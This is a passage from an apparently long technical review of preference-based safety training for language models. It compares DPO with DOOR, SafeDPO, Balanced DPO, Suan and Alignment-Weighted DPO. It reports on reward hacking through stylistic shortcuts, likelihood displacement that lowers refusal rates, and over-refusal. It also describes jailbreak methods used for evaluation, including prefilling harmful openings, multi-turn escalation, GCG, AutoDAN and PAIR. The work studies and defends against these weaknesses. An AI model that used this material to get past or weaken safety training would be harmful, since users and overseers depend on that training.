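Zhao and colleagues also measured how much DPO changed their models' predictions at each token of the training answers. They compared each trained model with the original using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The changes were concentrated on the first few tokens. The fall of 0.1 nats per token in the earlier example is therefore only an average, and the opening of a harmful answer may account for a large share of the total fall.

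Supervised fine-tuning on refusals spread the changes more evenly across positions, but its training data was augmented with examples in which a refusal follows the start of a harmful answer. Those examples may explain part of the difference.

They also put a harmful opening before the safe responses from the training data and measured the log-probability of the first 100 safe tokens. The DPO model gave these tokens a lower probability than the original model did. So if the model has already started a harmful answer, DPO has made it less likely to switch to that particular safe response.

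Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation for the concentration on early tokens. Once an answer has begun with an apology or with compliance, the rest is fairly predictable. Their theorem assumes that, after some position, the model gives each next token in the answer a probability above $1-\epsilon$. At the start of training, the gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions is then smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ here limits how strongly the logits respond to the parameters. Most of the learning therefore happens at the start of the answer, where the model could still either refuse or comply.

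Lyu and colleagues tested the assumption on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to about 0.5, short of the near-certainty the theorem requires. They argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible. However, $\epsilon=0.5$ gives a bound of $C$, which doesn't show that late tokens have smaller gradients. An average of 0.5 could combine many nearly certain tokens with some uncertain ones, and the argument would then hold for the nearly certain ones. I think the theorem plausibly explains the pattern Zhao and colleagues measured, though it doesn't predict its strength.

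### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training reduces the loss but the chosen responses become less likely on average. Its examples of models that complied after training on pairs of refusals come from an experiment with unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench. The researchers sampled two answers to each prompt from the model they were training, either Gemma-2B-IT or Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen response. If both had the same label, a reward model picked the chosen response.

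Gemma and Llama already refused most of the prompts, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After one pass through the training data, Gemma's refusal rate on those prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by an average of 59 nats in Gemma and 48 in Llama. Refusal was the only goal of this training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop in refusal rates.

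The researchers reproduced the effect with single tokens, where training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could sharply increase the probability of "Yes". Each token has a vector in the model, and the token becomes more likely as the model's internal state aligns with that vector. A DPO update moves the state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Because the two tokens have related meanings, the subtraction can cancel much of what they share. In Gemma-2B, the difference had a length of only 0.16 along the "No" vector and 3.14 at right angles to it. The update therefore did little to favour "No" and could raise the probability of any token whose vector aligned with the perpendicular part.

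This shift could be temporary. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, "Yes" gained 0.40 in probability on average within five training steps, in all eight runs where the loss fell steadily. By step 25, alternative spellings of "no" had become the tokens with the largest gains. The refusal experiment used about 370 pairs in batches of 32, or about a dozen updates, which is too few to show whether the refusals would have recovered with more training.

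For answers longer than one token, the researchers developed the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A hidden embedding is the internal vector from which the model predicts the next token. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2.$$

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly, so a change that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. The formula has the same form as the gradient entanglement condition for when the refusal's probability falls, but uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients.

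To test the score, the researchers trained three models on sets of 512 general preference pairs with different CHES scores. Training on higher-scoring sets lowered the probability of the chosen responses more, while training on the lowest-scoring sets raised it. Edit distance, which compares the wording of the two responses, did not predict these changes.

A longer rejected response tends to raise the CHES score, because hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always have positive inner products. A safety pair with a short refusal and a long plan therefore looks risky by that measure, so the researchers used a length-corrected version of the score for the refusal experiment. Pairs of two refusals, or of two compliant answers, generally ranked as more similar on this version than pairs with one of each. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant answers,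 also reduced refusal rates.

The most relevant result comes from a comparison set that paired human-labelled refusals as chosen responses with human-labelled compliant answers as rejected ones. The refusals gained an average of 54.6 nats in Gemma and 24.9 in Llama, and the refusal rate did not fall. The second case in the worked example, where the refusal loses 5 nats, is possible under the DPO loss but isn't typical of these pairs. The researchers used a learning rate five times lower for this set than for the models' own answers, so the comparison isn't entirely clean. Still, it suggests that pairs with a clear contrast between refusal and harm are much less likely to cause displacement than pairs of two refusals. With these clear pairs, I would worry more about early saturation.

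### What researchers have found since

Later work has confirmed that chosen responses often lose probability during training. In an experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen response's probability rose slowly at first and then declined, while the rejected one's fell throughout. A refusal that gains probability early in training can therefore still lose it later. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both probabilities falling in a 410-million-parameter model trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, with disproportionately large drops for answers that were already unlikely.

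Several groups attribute the problem to the way DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer shifts probability towards whatever is already most likely under the model. The effect is weaker if the model could plausibly have written the rejected answer, which is one reason the source of harmful answers matters. The thesis therefore proposes making rejected answers more likely before DPO starts. This would be awkward for harmful answers, because the model would first have to become more likely to produce them.

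According to *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the squeezing happens because updates against rejected answers make errors grow quickly along the directions in which the loss curves most steeply.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, links the effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already ranks far below the chosen ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but the sigmoid weight may not shrink enough to cancel the large gradient from the rejected answer. Saturation can therefore slow how quickly the model learns to refuse without fully preventing the harmful answer from disturbing it.

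Lowering the probability of rejected answers may also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated this effect from that of raising the probability of chosen answers. On examples unlike the training data, raising chosen answers at first moved the model towards the desired behaviour, while lowering rejected ones moved it away. Later in training, lowering rejected answers began to help, which the paper suggests may be one reason DPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning. If this also holds for safety training, using a loss that stops suppressing harmful answers early in training could reduce protection against unfamiliar requests.

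Researchers also disagree about what to do with pairs of similar responses. Filtering by CHES score removes them, but *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that they may still contain useful information, even if a loss based on the gap between the two responses handles them badly.

### When a less likely refusal is harmless

The log-probability of a chosen response measures the likelihood of one exact text. A model can refuse a request for help with a robbery in thousands of ways, and if probability shifts from "I can't help with that" to "I won't assist with this", the model is just as safe. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

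A model can refuse more often after training even if the chosen refusals become less likely. In one experiment, the researchers trained Gemma and Llama again on only the 5% of the models' own pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. The log-probability of the chosen refusals still fell by an average of 45.7 nats in Gemma and 27.7 in Llama, but both models refused more often than before training. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss on the full set made the chosen refusals more likely but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

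The same limitation applies to the token measurements by Zhao and colleagues, since a model can refuse after a harmful opening in different words from the refusal in the training data. DPO made both of their models harder to attack by prefilling, even though safe tokens from the training data had become less likely after a harmful opening. A falling log-probability doesn't by itself show whether the lost probability has gone to other refusals, harmful answers or nonsense, which is a reason to sample answers and count the refusals.

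## Which changes to the loss make better use of the same harmful answers?

In DPO, the refusal and the harmful answer share one sigmoid weight, so a large fall in the harmful answer's probability can nearly stop the model from learning the refusal. Several groups have kept the same pairs and changed the loss, but they disagree about what DPO gets wrong, and their changes sometimes do opposite things.

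### Requiring a larger gap

The smallest change delays the point at which the weight fades. SafeDPO (2025), which Cherednichenko and Klypa used as a baseline, subtracts a constant $\Delta$ inside the sigmoid when the chosen answer is safe and the rejected one is unsafe:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]-\Delta\big)\Big]$$

In the earlier example, the refusal had gained 2 nats and the harmful answer had lost 30, so DPO's sigmoid weight fell to 0.039. With $\Delta$ at 5, the weight would still be 0.86.

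The two answers still share that weight, so the loss also keeps lowering the harmful answer's probability for longer. This may harm the model's general abilities. Cherednichenko and Klypa had a judge model score answers to Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, on a scale of 1 to 5. Across eight model families, the SafeDPO models averaged between 1.55 and 2.50, and the DPO models between 2.78 and 3.89. However, the researchers used default settings for SafeDPO and tuned only their own method. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2-7B's score on school maths problems stayed at about 71% after training with SafeDPO.

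### Training on the two answers separately

DOOR (dual-objective optimization for refusal), the loss that Zhao and colleagues designed to replace DPO, doesn't compare the two answers at all. One term makes the refusal more likely and another makes the harmful answer less likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D},k}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta\big(y_w\mid x\oplus y_{l,<k}\big)-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,h(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

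The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the refusal, except that the refusal often starts partway through a harmful answer. For each example, the training code draws a random number $k$ between 1 and some maximum. It places the first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer after the prompt, written $x\oplus y_{l,<k}$, and trains the model to continue with the refusal. In the robbery case, the input is the request plus the first few words of a plan, and the model must learn to break off and decline. When $k$ is 1, no harmful tokens are added, so the example is a normal refusal.

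The second term is negative preference optimization (NPO), which uses only the harmful answer. Gradient ascent, a cruder way to make a model unlearn a text, keeps lowering the text's log-probability with constant weight, and Zhao and colleagues found that it badly damaged their models' general abilities. NPO instead uses a weight of $2\sigma(\beta h(y_l))$, which starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes less likely than under the reference model.

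In the example, the NPO weight on the harmful answer has fallen to 0.095, but the weight on the refusal is still 1 and stays there however unlikely the harmful answer becomes. Learning slows only when the refusal is likely, which is a more sensible stopping point than a large gap between the two answers.

A disadvantage is that the refusal term pushes the model towards the exact wording in the data, even when the model already declines in different words. The ordinary instructions mixed into training presumably limit the harm.

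Zhao and colleagues also expect DOOR to generalize better because its gradient has a term that lowers the logits of all answers, including ones outside the pair. Their published gradient omits the factor of 2 from the NPO loss. With that factor restored, the coefficient of the term is

$$\frac{1-r^\beta}{1+r^\beta},\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

This coefficient is zero at the start of training, when $r$ is 1, and approaches 1 only as the harmful answer loses probability. Any benefit would therefore come later than the published formula implies, since its coefficient is one half from the first step.

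### Where the harmful openings came from

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) had already proposed training a model to refuse after a harmful opening. They wanted to fix what they called shallow safety alignment, in which safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

Before any safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests in HEx-PHI. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. A model can thus appear safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal. Conversely, when they started the answers of safety-trained models with harmful text, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening got longer.

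Qi and colleagues argue that standard training data rarely corrects this. People who write example refusals don't begin with half of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it reliably starts with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalized. The researchers therefore added examples that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, and found that this often made models more robust to common attacks.

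Zhao and colleagues describe Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), also from 2024, as similarly teaching models to switch from an unsafe answer to a safe one at any point. Safe Unlearning, from the same year, combined refusal training with unlearning but did not use harmful openings. DOOR combines the two ideas, using the same harmful answer both to train the model to refuse partway through and to make that answer less likely.

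### Weighting the tokens that turn an answer around

After a harmful opening, a few words, such as "cannot", do most of the work of turning the answer into a refusal. W-DOOR, the weighted version of DOOR, multiplies the loss on each refusal token by a weight:

$$\omega_t=\left(\frac{\pi^*(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Ideally, $\pi^*$ would be a perfectly safe model, but Zhao and colleagues used a model already trained with a preference method such as DPO. The temperature $\tau$, which they set to 5, evens out the weights. If the DPO model assigns "cannot" 32 times the probability that the reference model does, that token gets a weight of 2. A token that is equally likely under both models gets a weight of 1.

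DPO can guide the weights even though, on average, it had made safe tokens less likely after a harmful opening, because the weights only need to identify the tokens that matter. The researchers found that in examples with harmful openings, words like "cannot" stood out, along with some noise. Without the openings, the weights mostly missed the meaningful words. Changing $\tau$ or the form of the weight made little difference to robustness.

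W-DOOR also lowered the probability of harmful tokens late in an answer more than DOOR did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because it puts less weight on refusal tokens that overlap with the harmful text, so the two loss terms interfere less. The NPO term may also explain the difference. At their setting of $\beta=0.5$, the NPO weight on a whole answer falls to 0.095 once the answer's log-probability has dropped by 6 nats. That drop could come from the first few tokens, leaving the rest nearly unchanged. The W-DOOR formula applies NPO to each token separately. If the code does the same, a large drop in the first tokens doesn't reduce the weight on later ones.

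### The results for DOOR

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with each loss and attacked the resulting models in four ways. In the prefilling attack, they started the answer with 3 to 25 tokens of harmful text. In the multi-turn attack, the conversation began harmlessly and escalated. GCG and AutoDAN search automatically for wording that makes a model comply. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is safer.

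| Training | Prefilling | Multi-turn | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.547 | 0.521 | 0.307 | 0.198 |
| Refusals only, with harmful openings | 0.071 | 0.511 | 0.143 | 0.136 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.521 | 0.133 | 0.138 |
| DOOR | 0.055 | 0.489 | 0.093 | 0.095 |
| W-DOOR | 0.034 | 0.447 | 0.093 | 0.088 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.338 | 0.213 | 0.045 | 0.000 |

Fine-tuning on refusals was about three times as effective as DPO against prefilling, even though it never directly lowered the probability of a harmful answer. It still used harmful answers, because its training data included their openings, as in the method of Qi and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues tested DPO with and without such openings and report that the openings helped DPO less, but they don't specify which version of DPO is in the table.

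The comparison therefore suggests that, against prefilling, training a model to recover from a harmful answer is more useful than making that answer the rejected response in a DPO pair. This is partly because the recovery training closely resembles the attack. Refusal training and DPO were about equal against GCG and AutoDAN, which are a fairer test. The comparison doesn't show that a developer can do without harmful answers.

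Adding NPO to the refusal training gives DOOR, which cut the success of both search attacks by about a third. Comparing these two rows gives the most direct evidence that lowering the probability of the harmful answer helps, provided that doing so doesn't reduce the weight on the refusal. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the improvement was similar for GCG but much smaller for prefilling, where refusal training had already reduced ASR to 0.010.

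None of these losses protected much against multi-turn attacks. In the Llama test, which used 94 fixed conversations, attacks succeeded 49 times against the original model (0.521) and 42 times against the W-DOOR model (0.447). On Gemma, DPO resisted multi-turn attacks better than either refusal training or DOOR. Zhao and colleagues point out that the training data contained no long conversations.

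Representation rerouting (RR), a 2024 method also known as circuit breakers, did far better in conversations, with 20 of 94 attacks succeeding. Unlike the other methods in the table, it works on the model's internal activations. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) describes it as intercepting harmful representations and redirecting them towards a refusal or incoherent text. Either outcome lowers ASR, though an incoherent reply is of little use. RR was also weaker than DPO against prefilling. Zhao and colleagues tested a publicly released RR model trained on data in the style of HarmBench, the benchmark they used for GCG and AutoDAN, so its low ASR on those attacks may overstate its robustness.

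The same study measured over-refusal on XSTest, but the results are hard to interpret. The refusal rate was 0.409 for the original Llama model, 0.456 for DPO, 0.407 for DOOR and 0.440 for W-DOOR. Zhao and colleagues say they used 350 safe prompts, but Cherednichenko and Klypa describe XSTest as having 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that a model should refuse. Every published rate matches a whole number of refusals out of 450, and several don't match any whole number out of 350, so Zhao and colleagues probably ran the full benchmark. In that case, a model that refused every unsafe prompt and no safe ones would score 0.444, and a rise from 0.409 to 0.440 could be an improvement.

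### Balancing how well the model understands each answer

Zhao, Wang and colleagues, a separate group from the one behind DOOR, trace DPO's weakness to the model understanding one answer in a pair better than the other. They argue that the model then overfits to that answer instead of learning why people prefer the chosen one. To measure understanding, they calculate

$$I(x,y)=H(y)-H(y\mid x),$$

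where $H(y)$ is the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt and $H(y\mid x)$ is the same uncertainty with the prompt. A large difference means that the prompt tells the model a lot about what comes next. They call this mutual information, though in the strict sense mutual information is an average over many prompts and answers and can't be negative, whereas this difference can be. It also measures how certain the model is, regardless of whether it expects the tokens actually in the answer.

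The researchers split 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF at the median difference in this score between the two answers, then trained models on each half with standard DPO. The less balanced half produced a larger gap between chosen and rejected answers during training but slightly less safe models. For Mistral-7B, the model trained on the more balanced half scored 1.28 percentage points better on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and 4 points better (8 of 200 prompts) on the unsafe part of XSTest. The direction of these differences supports the researchers' account, but the differences are small.

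Balanced DPO gives each answer its own multiplier inside the sigmoid:

$$\lambda_w=\frac{2\,I(x,y_l)^\alpha}{I(x,y_w)^\alpha+I(x,y_l)^\alpha},\qquad \lambda_l=\frac{2\,I(x,y_w)^\alpha}{I(x,y_w)^\alpha+I(x,y_l)^\alpha}$$

Here $\lambda_w$ multiplies the chosen answer's log-ratio, $\lambda_l$ multiplies the rejected one's, and $\alpha$ is 1.5. The answer the model has learned better gets the smaller multiplier. Another scaling factor restores the sigmoid weight that standard DPO uses, so the multipliers change the balance between the two answers without changing when the updates shrink.

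For unsafe requests, the models usually gave the safe answer the higher score. If a refusal scores twice as high as the harmful answer, the refusal's multiplier is 0.52 and the harmful answer's is 1.48. Balanced DPO then puts almost three times as much weight on lowering the harmful answer's probability as on raising the refusal's. Zhao, Cai and colleagues designed DOOR because they believed DPO already concentrated too much on suppressing harmful answers.

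Balanced DPO nevertheless outperformed DPO on every safety test in the study. On StrongREJECT, the share of safe answers rose from 84.0% to 92.0% for Qwen2-7B, from 70.3% to 73.5% for Mistral-7B, and from 78.9% to 85.6% for Vicuna-7B. The gain for Qwen may be somewhat inflated because the researchers chose $\alpha$ using that model's StrongREJECT scores. Against PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly revises its prompt, Qwen's share of safe answers rose from 76% to 80%, a difference of two answers out of 50.

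In the study's ablation, adding only the multipliers improved Qwen's StrongREJECT score by 1.3 points, and adding only the scaling factor improved it by 2.6. But with both multipliers set to 1, the scaling factor is also 1, and the loss is identical to DPO. Either the scaling-only version still used the unequal multipliers inside the scaling factor, or the 2.6-point gain is variation between runs. The study also uses only the unsafe half of XSTest, so it doesn't measure over-refusal, and some of the improvement could come from models refusing more often, even on safe prompts.

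### Using current probabilities instead of changes

Cherednichenko and Klypa object that DPO gives every pair the same starting weight, including pairs that the model already gets right. Their loss, Suan, uses the current probabilities of the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}+\tau\right)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\log\cosh\frac{h(y)}{2}$$

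The first term is weighted by $\sigma(-d-\tau)$, where $d$ is the refusal's current lead in log-probability and $\tau$ is 1. The weight is 0.0025 when the refusal leads by 5 nats, but 0.999 when an attack has put it 8 nats behind. With Suan, unlike DPO, the model therefore keeps learning from an attacked prompt while the refusal is still behind.

The second term pulls the probabilities of both answers back towards their values under the reference model. Its gradient with respect to each log-probability never exceeds $\beta/2$ in magnitude, which is 0.05 at the recommended setting of $\beta=0.1$. Other regularizers of this kind can grow until they dominate training. In a test with Gemma-2, DPO and SafeDPO greatly lowered the probability of the chosen answers, while Suan kept it close to its value under the reference model.

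This pull also applies to the harmful answer. Once the refusal leads the harmful answer by about 2 nats, the first term's weight drops to 0.05, and the pull towards the reference model can cancel that term's effect. If the two log-probabilities could move independently, a harmful answer that started out more likely than the refusal would end up only about seven times less likely than the refusal. DPO would usually push it much further down.

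The results fit this trade-off. Averaged over the eight model families, ASR on HarmBench fell from 39.6% after supervised fine-tuning to 11.6% with Suan and 4.8% with DPO. Suan had a higher ASR than DPO in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and safety benchmark. On the hard part of OR-Bench, however, Suan refused an average of 4.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 31.7% for DPO. Suan therefore has superior safety alignment, as claimed in the paper, only if that term includes answering harmless requests. Suan also answered more harmless requests than DPO at every value of $\beta$ tested on Llama-3.1, so this advantage doesn't seem to depend on one particular setting.

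Suan may not suit pairs of a short refusal and a long harmful answer. Suppose a model begins a refusal only 1% of the time, and each later token of a 20-token refusal has a probability of 0.7. The refusal's log-probability is about −11. A 300-token robbery plan whose tokens each have a probability of 0.6 has a log-probability of about −153. The refusal's log-probability is 142 nats higher, so the first term has almost no weight, even though the model nearly always complies. DPO's log-ratios avoid this because they compare each answer with its own starting probability. The PKU-SafeRLHF pairs used to train Suan are probably closer in length. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens might help with other datasets.

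### Weighting the reasoning and the final answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Hu and colleagues found that the reasoning and the answer didn't match in about 15% of unsafe outputs from such models. The reasoning might correctly identify a harmful request before the answer complied, or poor reasoning might precede a safe answer. Standard DPO treats the whole output as one text, so it can penalize good reasoning because a harmful answer followed it.

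The researchers also argue that ordinary refusals involve little reasoning. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they disabled the attention heads (parts of the network that combine information across tokens) that seemed most important for reasoning. Accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 41.4% to 23.8%, while the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell only from 100% to 99.6%. These requests were openly harmful, so the experiment doesn't show that better reasoning would help against disguised ones.

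To build pairs, Hu and colleagues first fine-tuned models to explain why they accept or refuse a request. Each model then wrote five answers to each of a set of jailbreak prompts. GPT-4o scored the reasoning, the final answer and the full output for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept pairs whose full scores differed by more than 0.5. Alignment-Weighted DPO calculates one DPO loss on the reasoning tokens and another on the final answer, then combines them:

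$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AW-DPO}}=\frac{d_r}{d_r+d_a}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{reasoning}}+\frac{d_a}{d_r+d_a}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{answer}}$$

Here $d_r$ is the difference in harmfulness between the chosen and rejected reasoning, and $d_a$ is the same difference for the final answers. If the rejected reasoning is more harmful by 0.1 and the rejected answer by 0.8, the reasoning gets 11% of the weight and the answer 89%.

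Splitting the loss also lets the model keep learning from the final answer when the gap in the reasoning is already large, which may matter as much as these percentages. In standard DPO, a gap of 30 nats in the reasoning would reduce the sigmoid weight to 0.0025 at the study's $\beta$ of 0.2, and the model would nearly stop learning from the final answer as well. With two losses, the final answer has its own sigmoid and keeps its weight until its own gap grows.

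If the chosen output has the safer answer but the more harmful reasoning, $d_r$ and $d_a$ have opposite signs and the formula makes one weight negative. Training then increases the DPO loss on the part with that weight, and the formula doesn't limit the increase. If the two differences nearly cancel, both weights become very large in magnitude. Hu and colleagues multiplied the weights by 0.2 to stabilize training, but don't say how they handled such pairs.

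The main results for Alignment-Weighted DPO cover SORRY-Bench's plain requests and its 20 ways of rewording them. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate was 0.81% for Alignment-Weighted DPO and 1.00% for DPO. On Llama-2-7B, it was 3.41% and 9.11%, with most of the difference in requests translated into other languages. But the DPO models had started from plain refusals and trained on BeaverTails preferences, so the loss was not the only difference. When both losses used the same data on Llama-3.1-8B, Alignment-Weighted DPO was safer and did slightly better on general knowledge, though the paper shows this only in a chart, without exact figures.

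The pairs also worked best for the model that generated them. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs generated by Llama-2-7B, its ASR was 1.69%, about twice its ASR after training on its own pairs. They did not test over-refusal, and all their preference pairs came from harmful prompts, although the source dataset also contains harmless prompts that look similar.

Hu and colleagues report that, in another test, the models remained safe when an attack made them skip their reasoning. This is reassuring, but it suggests that the improved refusals may not depend on the reasoning.

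### Where the diagnoses conflict

The table compares the weights that four of these losses give to the same two pairs. In each cell, the first number is the upward weight on the refusal and the second is the downward weight on the harmful answer. The first pair responds to a plain request, and before training the refusal's log-probability is 20 nats above the harmful answer's. The second pair responds to an attacked prompt, and its refusal started 40 nats below the harmful answer. Training has since raised that refusal by 2 nats and lowered the harmful answer by 30, which leaves the refusal 8 nats below.

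| Loss | Plain request, already refused | Attacked prompt, refusal still behind |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.039 / 0.039 |
| DOOR | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0.095 |
| Balanced DPO | 0.26 / 0.74 | 0.020 / 0.058 |
| Suan | 0 / 0 | 0.96 / 0.95 |

These figures are based on $\beta = 0.1$ and, for Balanced DPO, the assumption that the refusal has twice the harmful answer's mutual information. They omit the constant factor $\beta$ in the gradients of DPO and Balanced DPO because the optimiser largely cancels it. Alignment-Weighted DPO multiplies DPO's weights within each part of the output by that part's share.

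Only the DOOR and Suan losses still train the model much on the attacked prompt, the case that matters most for pairs built from a model's own failures. On the plain request, which the model already refuses, DOOR trains on the refusal at full strength, while the Suan loss gives the pair no weight. That may be one reason models trained with the Suan loss refuse so few harmless requests.

Balanced DPO is harder to reconcile with DOOR because it often reduces the refusal's weight and still improves on DPO. Differences in training may explain some of this. Zhao, Cai and colleagues trained for ten passes over 400 pairs with $\beta$ at 0.5, so most pairs had probably saturated long before the end. Zhao, Wang and colleagues made a single pass over 20,000 pairs, so saturation had less time to do damage. A developer with a few hundred carefully checked harmful answers therefore has more reason to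 choose DOOR than one with a large preference dataset. None of the three studies from 2026 used DOOR as a baseline, so there is no direct test of whether their losses would do better on such a small set.

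## How different should the harmful answer be from the safe one?

The harmful answer can come from the same model as the safe one and resemble it closely, or the two can differ in author, length, tone and content. Large differences make the labels easier to agree on and make it less likely that training lowers the probability of the refusal along with that of the harmful answer. However, they also give the model more ways to tell the answers apart by features unrelated to harm, such as length or tone.

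### Seven ways to build the pairs

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *More is Less*. They fine-tuned six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then ran DPO on pairs for the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, changing only where the two answers came from. In some versions, a reward model scored several candidates and picked the best and worst. In others, an outside answer automatically became the chosen response and the target model's own answer became the rejected one. *More is Less* describes no check on whether that rejected answer was harmful.

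The table gives attack success rates as judged by GPT-4o. The last column is the average of the six published figures for each method.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model's best answer | Target model's worst answer | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Best answer from 11 models | Worst answer from 11 models | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Human-preferred answer in the dataset | The other answer in the dataset | 0.27 | 0.26 |
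| Best answer from the six small models | Worst answer from the six small models | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's answer | Target model's answer | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| A larger model's answer | Target model's answer | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Human-preferred answer in the dataset | Target model's answer | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Every model was safest after training on its own best and worst answers. The three methods that automatically rejected the target model's answer did worst, even when GPT-4o, a much stronger model, wrote the chosen response. A second experiment with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data gave similar results.

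The same methods made almost no difference on general prompts, where the average score on five standard benchmarks varied by at most two percentage points within any model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the problem is specific to safety. But those benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense, which a short round of preference training barely changes, so they might miss a shortcut the model had learned.

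The safety test used only the first 100 prompts in AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference between 16 and 27 harmful answers could be due to chance, but the difference between 16 and 56 almost certainly isn't. The agreement across all six models is stronger evidence than any single figure.

The ASR that Wang and colleagues report on AdvBench mostly measures whether a model refuses undisguised requests. They call AdvBench a jailbreaking test, but they describe no attack that disguises the requests, and the example they print is openly harmful. They did not measure over-refusal. Their full results also omit the models' ASR before DPO, so they don't show whether training on GPT-4o's answers made the models less safe or only failed to make them safer.

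The ranking also depends on how harmful answers are counted. The second measure counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. By that measure, the pool of 11 models was best or tied for best every time, and the ASR of Llama-2-7B trained on its own answers was 66%, compared with 10% when GPT-4o judged the answers. GPT-4o is probably the better judge, but the gap suggests that models trained on their own answers often avoid harm without giving a recognisable refusal.

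### A loss that falls too fast

When the chosen responses came from GPT-4o, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps and stayed there. When both the chosen and rejected responses came from the model itself, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high. A near-zero loss is a problem because the sigmoid weight is then also close to zero, so the model has nearly stopped learning from the pairs.

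Wang and colleagues interpret the rapid fall as reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the training objective without learning what the developer intended. In the robbery example, GPT-4o's refusal might be polished and the small model's plan repetitive. Training could then reduce the loss by making polished text more likely and repetitive text less likely, which would produce a model that writes a polished robbery plan.

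The researchers trained a linear classifier on each dataset to measure how easy the chosen and rejected responses were to tell apart. The classifier scores each text by a weighted sum of its features and labels it according to that score. The scores of chosen and rejected responses hardly overlapped for the GPT-4o pairs, but overlapped much more when the model had written both responses.

The researchers then plotted ASR against the classifier's loss for all six models and seven datasets. ASR was high where the classifier separated the answers almost perfectly, lowest at moderate separability, and somewhat higher again where the classifier struggled. They suggest that models learn style from very easy pairs, while pairs that are too hard differ little in safety or have inconsistent labels.

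This pattern doesn't establish that separability causes the problem. A refusal and a harmful answer should be fairly easy to separate even in ideal data, and the classifier's loss doesn't show whether it relied on harmfulness or writing style to tell them apart. Separability also isn't the only difference between the methods, since those that automatically rejected the target model's answer had no judge compare the two answers for safety.

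The researchers tried to find the shortcut by removing possible cues from the pairs of human-preferred answers and the model's own answers. Before any change, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.51, matching the result for Llama-2-7B.

- Matching the average length of chosen and rejected responses gave an ASR of 0.49.
- Removing stray role labels, list symbols and other formatting gave 0.60.
- Keeping only pairs in which GPT-4 rated both answers equally relevant to the prompt gave 0.53.

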